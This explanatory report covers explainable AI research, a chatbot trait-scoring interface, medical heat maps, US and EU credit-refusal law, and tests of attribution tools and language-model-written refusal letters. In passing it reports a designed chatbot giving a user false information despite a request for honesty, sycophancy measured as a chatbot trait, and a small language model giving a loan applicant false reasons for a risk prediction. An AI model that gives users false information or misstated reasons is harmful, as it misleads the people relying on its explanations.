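Changing how people receive an explanation may work better than relying on their logic. Danry and colleagues describe research by Buçinca and colleagues in which limiting people's access to the AI's recommendations, so that they had to think for themselves, significantly reduced over-reliance in choices about healthy food. People found this more demanding. In an earlier study by Danry's group, people recognised flawed statements better when an AI system turned its explanations into questions than when an always-correct system explained the answer. Vasconcelos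 and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance, so the disappointing results above do not apply to every task and design.

### Showing a chatbot's traits in advance

People who design their own chatbots usually do so by writing a system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a conversation begins. They need to predict how the chatbot will behave. A Media Lab interface examines the model's response to the prompt and displays the traits the chatbot is likely to have. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn compares the interface to a brain scan for AI. He and two students presented it at a conference in July 2026. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes the method and a user study.

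For each trait, such as empathy, another language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for empathy and the other for detachment. The chatbot's language model, Llama-3.2-3B, follows each instruction in answering 40 questions. The researchers average the model's internal numbers over the empathetic answers and subtract the average for the detached ones. The result is a list of numbers, b, that points in the direction of empathy. When a user writes a system prompt, the interface takes the internal numbers at its end, a, and calculates

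score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. For example, if a is (2, 1) and b is (3, 4), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. A negative score indicates the opposite trait. The interface rescales the scores and draws them as a circular chart, with longer segments for stronger traits.

Karny and colleagues checked the scores on system prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained a little over half for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) and 34% for hallucination (making up information). The interface is therefore weakest on some of the traits that users most need to know about. The check also did not test whether the scores matched how the finished chatbots behaved.

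In the user study, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before they saw any scores, they predicted its traits. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, expecting more empathy and honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. Their predictions did rise and fall with the scores, so they weren't just guessing. But Karny and colleagues treat the scores as the truth, and they acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the same scale as the scores may have exaggerated the errors.

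About half of the people then saw the chart, and they rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. Their average trust in the chatbot was 5.60, compared with 5.13 among those who did not see the chart, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. But the rise in trust from before the conversation to after it did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused the gap.

The chart had no measurable effect on what people did. Both groups revised their prompts about equally often, ended up with chatbots that had similar traits, and felt equally able to predict unintended behaviour. Nobody tested whether the chart improved their actual predictions. It did give one person a useful warning. They had asked for honesty, but the chart indicated that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave them false information. People like the chart, but there is no evidence so far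 that it helps them build safer chatbots. Ten minutes designing a supportive chatbot may be too easy a test, and Karny and colleagues propose longer studies and harder tasks.

### Explanations for individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods are unlikely to give doctors good reason to trust a decision about an individual patient. For example, when a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, a heat map might highlight the patient's lower left lung. The highlighted area could contain a suspicious shadow, part of the heart's outline and a texture produced by the scanner, and the map does not show which of them mattered. A doctor who sees the shadow will naturally assume that the model used it, and will find the explanation convincing because of that assumption.

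Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly instead, both where their developers built them and elsewhere. Medicine already accepts some drugs because trials show they work, even though nobody fully understands how. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, likewise warn against requiring post hoc explanations. They call the false sense of insight that such explanations create "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). Rudin shares their distrust of post hoc explanations but would replace the opaque model with a simpler one, whereas they would allow an opaque model if it performs best.

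Heat maps have also done badly in direct tests. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays. This shows that a doctor shouldn't use a heat map to find a lesion, but it doesn't show that the map misrepresents how the model made its diagnosis. If the model relied on the wrong part of the image, an accurate map of its reasoning would highlight that part.

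The quality of an explanation may also depend on who the patient is. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, a study whose authors include Ghassemi, examined simple models that imitate an opaque one. They measured how closely each imitation matched the original for different groups of people. Suppose an imitation agrees with the original in 95% of cases for a group that makes up four-fifths of patients, and in 70% of cases for everyone else. Its overall agreement is

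0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

A doctor who knows only the 90% figure will trust explanations for the smaller group far too much. Balagopalan and colleagues found significant gaps of this kind across four explanation methods, using data from finance, health care, college admissions and the justice system. Training the imitations to do well on every group narrowed the gaps in some settings but not all, so the researchers recommend telling users about any gap that remains.

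Ghassemi does think explanations can and should help people audit AI systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. An auditor can compare many cases and test a suspicion with experiments, which a doctor with one patient usually can't do.

But auditing works much less well when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted irrelevant cues in pictures and trained image models to rely on them. They tested whether feature attributions, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know about it. The methods were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see. A slight blur in the background, for example, is much harder to spot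 than the snow in the husky-and-wolf experiment. Feature attributions also raised false alarms, pointing to a planted cue even when the model did not rely on it.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of these criticisms but argue that clinical testing alone can't prevent people from losing control of AI systems. They have a point, because a trial shows how often a model is wrong but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Explanations could help in individual cases if they helped doctors recognise the model's mistakes. The experiments on apartment prices and beer reviews give little reason to assume this, although the participants were not doctors.

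Another reply is that a slightly less accurate model could lead to better treatment if doctors understand it, because they may misuse or ignore a more accurate model that they don't understand. This is plausible, but whether it is true for a given illness depends on how doctors use each model. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning doctors to one model or the other and comparing how their patients fare.

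## What the law requires when credit is refused

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give reasons, whether or not they help, while a hospital can decide whether its doctors see explanations. In the European Union (EU), people can ask how an automated system assessed them and then challenge the result.

### The American duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and gave refused applicants a right to a statement of reasons. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a statement is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, or refusing to lend in substantially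 the amount or on substantially the terms requested. It does not include refusing further credit to someone already behind on the same account.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which fills in the details of the Act. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on court rulings and a 1976 Senate report to explain the purpose of the duty. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn how they might improve their credit, and they can correct the mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. Congress also expected the notices to increase competition.

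According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the lender offers different terms instead, it must send a notice only if the applicant does not accept them. Someone who accepts a smaller or more expensive loan may never learn why they didn't get the one they wanted.

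The duty applies to human decisions as well as automated ones. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must be factors that the officer actually reviewed. When a model and an officer each handle one stage, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model's score is inconclusive and the officer then refuses credit, the reasons must come from both stages.

### What "specific" and "principal" exclude

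The Act requires lenders to give specific reasons, and section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B adds that these must include the principal ones. A lender cannot say only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The regulation expressly rejects both answers as too vague, and neither explains why the applicant fell short.

The official commentary on the regulation also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to a legal definition of a faithful explanation. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the notice must include that reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the notice must include that fact.

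But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. For the invented lender, whose formula is 24L + 40(U × S), "credit card balances" and "length of credit history" would probably be enough.

The section does not define "principal". A lender must give every principal reason, even if there are more than four, although the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If the invented lender named only the late payment, it would be naming a factor that its model scores but leaving out the two that decided the case.

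The commentary suggests two benchmarks for identifying the principal reasons, and they can give different answers. One is the average points of applicants who barely passed, and the other is the average points of all applicants. The second invented lender, for example, calculates a score of 24L + 20U + 20S and refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. The applicants who barely passed scored 24, so each of them had only a late payment. Suppose that 10% of all applicants have a late payment, half have nearly full cards and half have a short history.

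| | Late payment | Full cards | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Average for narrow passes | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess over narrow passes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average for all applicants | 2.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Excess over all applicants | 21.6 | 10 | 10 |

The commentary allows both comparisons, even though the first leaves out the late payment and the second puts it at the top. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. For a model that only adds up points, SHAP gives exactly these excesses if the lender uses the same two groups as reference cases.

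Both comparisons require each factor to have its own points, so the first lender can't use either until someone decides how to split its 40 joint points.

### A separate duty for credit scores

Many lenders rely partly on a score that a credit bureau has calculated. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers these scores. Amendments that took effect in 2011 require a lender to disclose any credit score it used in an adverse decision, along with related information, according to the Federal Register (2011). That information includes up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

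The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains how the two duties differ. The FCRA defines key factors by their effect on the individual's score and requires them to be listed in order of importance, but Regulation B does not require a ranking. The FCRA also applies to landlords, employers, insurers and anyone else who acts on a consumer report, while ECOA's duty applies only to creditors.

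Meeting one duty does not satisfy the other. Suppose a lender considers both a bureau's score and the applicant's income, and refuses the applicant because their income is too low. The bureau's list might begin with a late payment. That would correctly explain the score but give the wrong reason for the refusal, and the applicant might spend a year repairing a credit record that was already good enough.

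### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use a model that is too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. ECOA makes no exception for any technology, so a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

In an endnote to its guidance, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Rudin makes the same objection, but the CFPB did not conclude, as she does, that lenders should use simple models instead. It also did not say what kind of validation would be enough.

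The CFPB's 2023 circular covered how lenders word their reasons for refusing credit. The agency publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were ticking the closest one even when it wasn't the actual reason. An appendix to Regulation B already prohibited this, and the circular added examples for models that use unusual data.

| What the lender relied on | Wording that is too vague | Where the example comes from |
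|---|---|---|
| References from banks only | "Insufficient credit references" | Regulation B |
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | 2023 circular |
| The kind of shop a customer uses | "Purchasing history" | 2023 circular |

The last example resembles a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit lines because of where they shopped, including pawn shops and night clubs. Few people would guess that going to a night club had lowered their credit limit, even if the lender gave "purchasing history" as the reason.

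The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance easier, that it is cutting back its enforcement, and that it believes nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. The agency did not single out either circular as wrong, and it left open the possibility of bringing back some of the withdrawn guidance.

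The circulars had never been binding, and the Act and Regulation B stayed in force. Most of what the circulars required came from those texts, including the ban on ticking the nearest box and the requirement to give factors "actually considered or scored". The Act also still supports the argument against models that nobody can explain, because a lender that doesn't know its specific reasons cannot state them. The loss is greater for the points that appeared only in the circulars, especially the warning that lenders must validate post hoc explanations. A lender could now argue that no rule requires such checks, although an inaccurate notice would still break the law.

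Enforcement is a bigger practical change, because lenders now have less reason to fear a CFPB investigation. But state attorneys general and bank regulators can still act, and applicants can sue. The rulings that the 2022 circular quotes on the purpose of the duty came from private lawsuits.

### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits against it

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that amended Regulation B in three ways, summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Most importantly, the rule removed the principle of disparate impact from the regulation and declared that ECOA does not recognise it. Under this principle, a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others without good justification, even if nobody intended that. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

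None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* did not change when the rule took effect on 21 July.

But the rule reduces what an applicant can do with the reasons. Suppose a notice reveals that a model marked someone down for living in a certain district, and that this excludes far more black applicants than white ones. Under the old regulation, the applicant could argue that the lender had no adequate justification for using the district, but now they would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* quotes new commentary under which neutral criteria are still illegal if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a protected group. A notice that gives "area of residence" as the reason identifies the criterion but offers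 little evidence of intent, particularly if a model found the pattern by itself.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies whose work includes helping lenders analyse their decisions for discrimination. The plaintiffs argue that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics uses the same language the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised disparate impact in employment law. The CFPB replies that the text of ECOA does not mention disparate-impact claims, and that the original regulation relied on the Act's legislative history.

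According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so lenders are subject to the new version. The two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, over the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The required contents of a notice will stay the same even if the plaintiffs win both cases.

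### What bank examiners will look at

Another US regulator has addressed explanation from the bank's side. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework focuses on generative AI, such as language models, and on agents that act on their own. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* notes that model risk guidance from April 2026 left out both.

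Under the OCC's framework, examiners are to look harder at AI systems that can do more damage. The framework sets no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors examiners may weigh, including whether a decision can be reversed, how much the system does without a person, and whether anyone can explain or trace its outputs. The framework has four levels of risk, and instant credit decisions are in the highest, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). An employee merely clicking "approve" does not count as oversight, and the bank remains responsible if its AI breaks the law.

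The framework gives banks a reason to keep records of how a language model reached a credit decision, but it doesn't directly help the applicant. A log that lets an examiner trace an output may be far too technical for an adverse action notice. The framework also covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, which excludes many nonbank lenders.

### The European right to contest an automated decision

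In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

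Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone subject to an automated decision can find out what they would be contesting by asking for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The GDPR's non-binding preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.

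Credit scoring raised a further problem, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan. In a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the items it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

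The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got a proper explanation, because the duty to explain would have fallen only on the lender, which did not know the agency's scoring method. US law addresses the same problem by requiring the lender to disclose both its own reasons and the factors behind the score.

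The Court of Justice addressed what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency resisted, citing trade secrets, and an Austrian court found that it had not told her enough. When she tried to have that ruling enforced, the city of Vienna decided that the agency had already met its obligations. She appealed, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

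The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The printout of 50 million parameters that would fully describe an image classifier would therefore fail the European test, however accurate. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

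The court ruled that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by declaring its method a trade secret, and that a national law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. But the person does not automatically get to see everything. If the company believes that some of the information is protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. At least someone outside the company then sees the full method. How well this works depends on whether the authority or judge can tell which details the person needs, which may require technical help.

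### The new credit directive and the AI Act

These GDPR articles cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could fall outside them by having an employee make the final decision. The SCHUFA ruling may still apply to the score if the employee nearly always follows it, but if the employee exercises real judgement, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under these articles.

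The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws of the member states. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell consumers about these rights. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

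Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can request it from whoever used the system. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

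A 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, so applicants can't expect much from it before then. Even afterwards, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It could matter most for mortgages, which the new directive doesn't cover and where an employee often makes the final decision with a model's help.

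### Reasons for an outcome or grounds for a challenge

| Law | What triggers it | What the person can get | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA (US) | Any refusal of credit, by a person or a model | The specific principal reasons | No |
| FCRA (US) | Use of a credit score in an adverse decision | The score and its key factors | No |
| GDPR (EU) | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic | Usually |
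| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No |

The first invented lender could satisfy US law by listing "credit card balances" and "length of credit history". The list is accurate, but it doesn't reveal that the two factors count only in combination. The applicant might conclude that both have to improve, and wait years for a longer credit history when paying down the cards would have been enough. European law would require the lender to describe the principle it applied, so the explanation should mention the combination. The applicant could then argue, for example, that the cards were full because of one emergency, and ask a person to review the case.

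The American system has the advantage of reaching more people. Many refused applicants receive their reasons without asking, whether or not a model was involved. In Europe, an applicant has to know about the right to an explanation, request one and perhaps fight over trade secrets, as the Austrian customer did over a €10 phone contract. The short American reasons are also easier to compare across thousands of refusals, which helps investigators look for patterns.

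US and European law both require explanations to be accurate. The US commentary requires the factors "actually considered or scored", and the European court requires the principles "actually applied". Neither text specifies how closely an approximate explanation must match the model, or how a lender should check this. But under both, lenders must give each individual an accurate explanation, so a method that is right for nine applicants out of ten still breaks the rule for the tenth.

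## Whether present methods can give true reasons for a credit refusal

A lender that uses a complex model has to turn its output into a few reasons that are accurate for the applicant who receives them. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe the procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The software compares the refused applicant with an approved reference case, groups related features into factors that a refusal letter can name, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Other lenders' methods differ in detail but involve similar choices, and each choice can make the stated reasons false.

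### From the score to the letter

Even an accurate attribution can give the wrong reasons for a refusal if it explains something other than the decision. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, give the example of a lender that refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on record. An explanation of the model's score would miss that reason. The same problem can arise when a model has several parts. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from five smaller models and a network that combines their outputs. They ran SHAP on the whole system, because scores for one part would have described a model that did not make the decision.

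The next choice is the reference case, meaning the applicants with whom a refused person is compared. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured the effect of this choice on simulated credit records, for which they knew the true risk formula. They refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and compared each person in a sample of those refused with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. Replacing those 50 with the narrow passers whom the model treated as most similar to the refused person changed the leading reason in 32% of cases. Keeping the original 50 but replacing the model with the true formula changed it in only about 7%.

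One of these applicants had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The table shows how much each factor added to the applicant's risk, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default).

| Comparison group | Overdue payments | Use of credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow passers in general | +1.87 | −0.07 |
| Most similar narrow passers | +0.61 | +1.14 |

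The general group, like the applicant, used 53% of their limits on average, so the applicant's borrowing explained none of the gap. Everyone in the similar group had also been late with payments, but that group used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference case should be close to the cutoff, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. But both of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison groups were close to the cutoff, so the advice narrows the choice of reference case but doesn't decide between those two groups.

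An attribution method then has to divide any effect that several factors produce jointly. Shanklin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the history and the card use, so a refusal letter that lists two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would remove all 4. If the credit bureau had recorded the card use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

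Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this example but fail on others. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would treat neither factor as contributing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask lenders to explain why their way of dividing joint effects suits the letter's purpose, rather than proposing a replacement rule.

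Grouping can also change the order of the reasons. Against a spotless reference case, the invented lender's applicant gets 24 points for the late payment and 20 each for the full cards and the short history. If the lender treats the cards and the history as one factor, that factor gets 40 points and ranks first. If it instead combines the late payment and the short history as "credit history", that factor gets 44 and the cards get 20. The applicant would then have to guess which part of their credit history was the problem.

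Grouping variables is sometimes unavoidable. Sudjianto and Burakov group a card's balance, its limit and the percentage of the limit used, because any two of them determine the third. But a lender can't tell from the group's score which of the three to name as the reason for refusal.

One feature can also mask the influence of others. Each loan in Pratama and Tseng's data has a grade based partly on the borrower's credit record. Their model relied heavily on the grade and hardly at all on the entry for past defaults, which ranked 16th of 17 features. A refusal letter based on these rankings would leave out past defaults even when they had lowered the grade. It might cite the grade instead, but that is close to saying the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, a reason that is too vague under US rules.

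The lender must then decide how many factors to list. In Pratama and Tseng's model, an applicant's top four features accounted for 72% of the total attribution on average, so four reasons would leave out more than a quarter of it. Finally, someone has to put the features into words. A model might treat mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features, and a lender would probably merge them into "mortgage delinquency". This is easier to read and usually harmless, but rewording can also turn an unusual feature into a familiar reason that was not the real one.

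### The letters the invented lender could send

The invented lender computes 24L + 40(U × S) and refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. Its refused applicant scores 64. The lender would approve six combinations of features, and any of them could be the reference case. Suppose its software lists up to two features as reasons, in order of their Shapley values, and leaves out any feature whose Shapley value is zero.

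| Reference case | Its score | Late payment | Full cards | Short history | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 24 | 20 | 20 | "Recent late payment", then one of the other two |
| Short history only | 0 | 24 | 40 | 0 | "High card balances; recent late payment" |
| Full cards only | 0 | 24 | 0 | 40 | "Short credit history; recent late payment" |
| Late payment only | 24 | 0 | 20 | 20 | "High card balances; short credit history" |
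| Late payment and short history | 24 | 0 | 40 | 0 | "High card balances" |
| Late payment and full cards | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40 | "Short credit history" |

Every reason in the table refers to a feature that raised this applicant's score above the reference case's, and every number is correct. All six letters explain the score truthfully, but the first three wrongly give the late payment as a reason for the refusal, when it never affects this lender's decisions. The comparison with a spotless applicant gives the worst letter, which lists the late payment first and leaves out one of the two reasons that mattered.

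The last three reference cases score 24, as close to the cutoff as an approved applicant can get. None of their letters mentions the late payment, which supports Shanklin and colleagues' advice. But only one of the three letters includes both features that led to the refusal.

Even when the reasons are averaged over many applicants who narrowly passed, they still depend on who those applicants are, though the refused applicant and the model stay the same. If 80% of those who passed have a late payment and a short history, and 10% are in each of the other two groups, the refused applicant's full credit cards get 34 points and the short history gets 6. If the three groups are equal in size, the full cards and the short history get 20 points each.

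An accurate letter would have to describe the combination: "We refused your application because your cards are nearly full and your credit history is short. We would have approved it if only one of these had been true." A list of separate reasons can't express this, whichever method the lender uses to rank them.

### How well the tools do on lending models

In 2023 FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford published what they believed was the only public, independent test of commercial and open-source explanation tools for consumer lending. Blattner and colleagues used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 credit-card applicants. They trained two simpler models on 44 features (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex models on 652 (a larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees). The lender in their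 experiment refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 10%.

Five companies' tools and four open-source versions each named four features as the reasons for refusing each of 3,000 applicants. Since nobody knew the true reasons, Blattner and colleagues tested these features in two indirect ways:

- The lookalike test finds another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. If the model would approve the lookalike, something else must have mattered.
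- The change test improves the four named features and records how far the predicted risk falls, and whether the model would now approve the applicant.

They also ran both tests with four features picked at random. Good reasons score low on the lookalike test and high on the change test.

| How the four features were chosen | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
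|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful features (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, perhaps partly because of how the tools sorted their results. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the size of their scores, regardless of whether the features raised or lowered the risk, so a feature that helped the applicant could appear as a reason for the refusal. Two other SHAP tools did the same, and the worse of them approved 24% of lookalikes. A lender could therefore buy a tool based on a sound method and still get poor reasons because of one setting.

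The 4% for the best group is encouraging, but the law requires accurate reasons for every applicant. In roughly one case in 25, someone who closely matched the applicant on all four stated reasons would have been approved. The lookalike test can also pass a wrong reason. If people with many recent inquiries usually have high balances too, a lookalike with many inquiries will probably be refused, even if the model only uses the balances. The change test is better at catching this, and the four best tools passed a stricter version of it. Changing the features they identified always reduced the risk by more than changing the features most closely correlated with them.

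Tools that did well on these tests still often gave different reasons. On the complex models, any two of the four best tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons for the same applicant. Grouping the features by the kind of information they contained raised this to about 2.3. Two lenders using the same model but different tools could therefore send the same applicant rather different letters.

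The tools did worse at finding ways for applicants to gain approval within a year. For XGBoost, the suggested changes led to approval for an average of 36% of applicants. The most successful tool reached 98%, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. For 37% of applicants, the reasons for the refusal and the suggested changes shared no features, so a tool that explains refusals well may give little useful advice.

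The study did not cover the last step, in which the lender puts the reasons into words, because the credit bureau required some feature names to be hidden and few of the companies offered this service anyway. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and many refused applicants were far from the cutoff, which made the change test harder to pass.

### What examiners found

Some lenders had not done even this kind of testing. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covers recent examinations of companies that make car loans with machine-learning models, some of which used more than 1,000 variables. Examiners found that the companies had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons based on a model's score. The companies also had not validated that this process produced accurate results.

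The examiners told the companies to test and validate their methods. The companies changed their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. The examiners had found that nobody had checked whether the notices were right, which does not show that they were wrong. The CFPB did not disclose how many companies were involved or whether any applicant had received a false reason.

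The companies also had little guidance on what checks would be sufficient. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) points out that the CFPB had still not specified a method for deriving reasons from a machine-learning model. Four months later, the agency withdrew its guidance on validating such methods.

### Letters written by language models

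A lender might use a language model to write the letter, but the results depend heavily on what the prompt contains. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash using a dataset of 39,239 loans from the US company LendingClub, with 24 features each. When the prompt included the correct ranking of features, the language models almost always kept the right features at the top. When they had to work out the ranking themselves, their rankings generally matched the credit model's poorly. Worked examples in the prompt brought the rankings closer for logistic regression, but not consistently for XGBoost, where features interact.

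A language model can copy a ranking of features more easily than it can explain them accurately in a paragraph. Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a small language model, the four most important features for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model had predicted a 94% risk of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2 left out the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the prediction.

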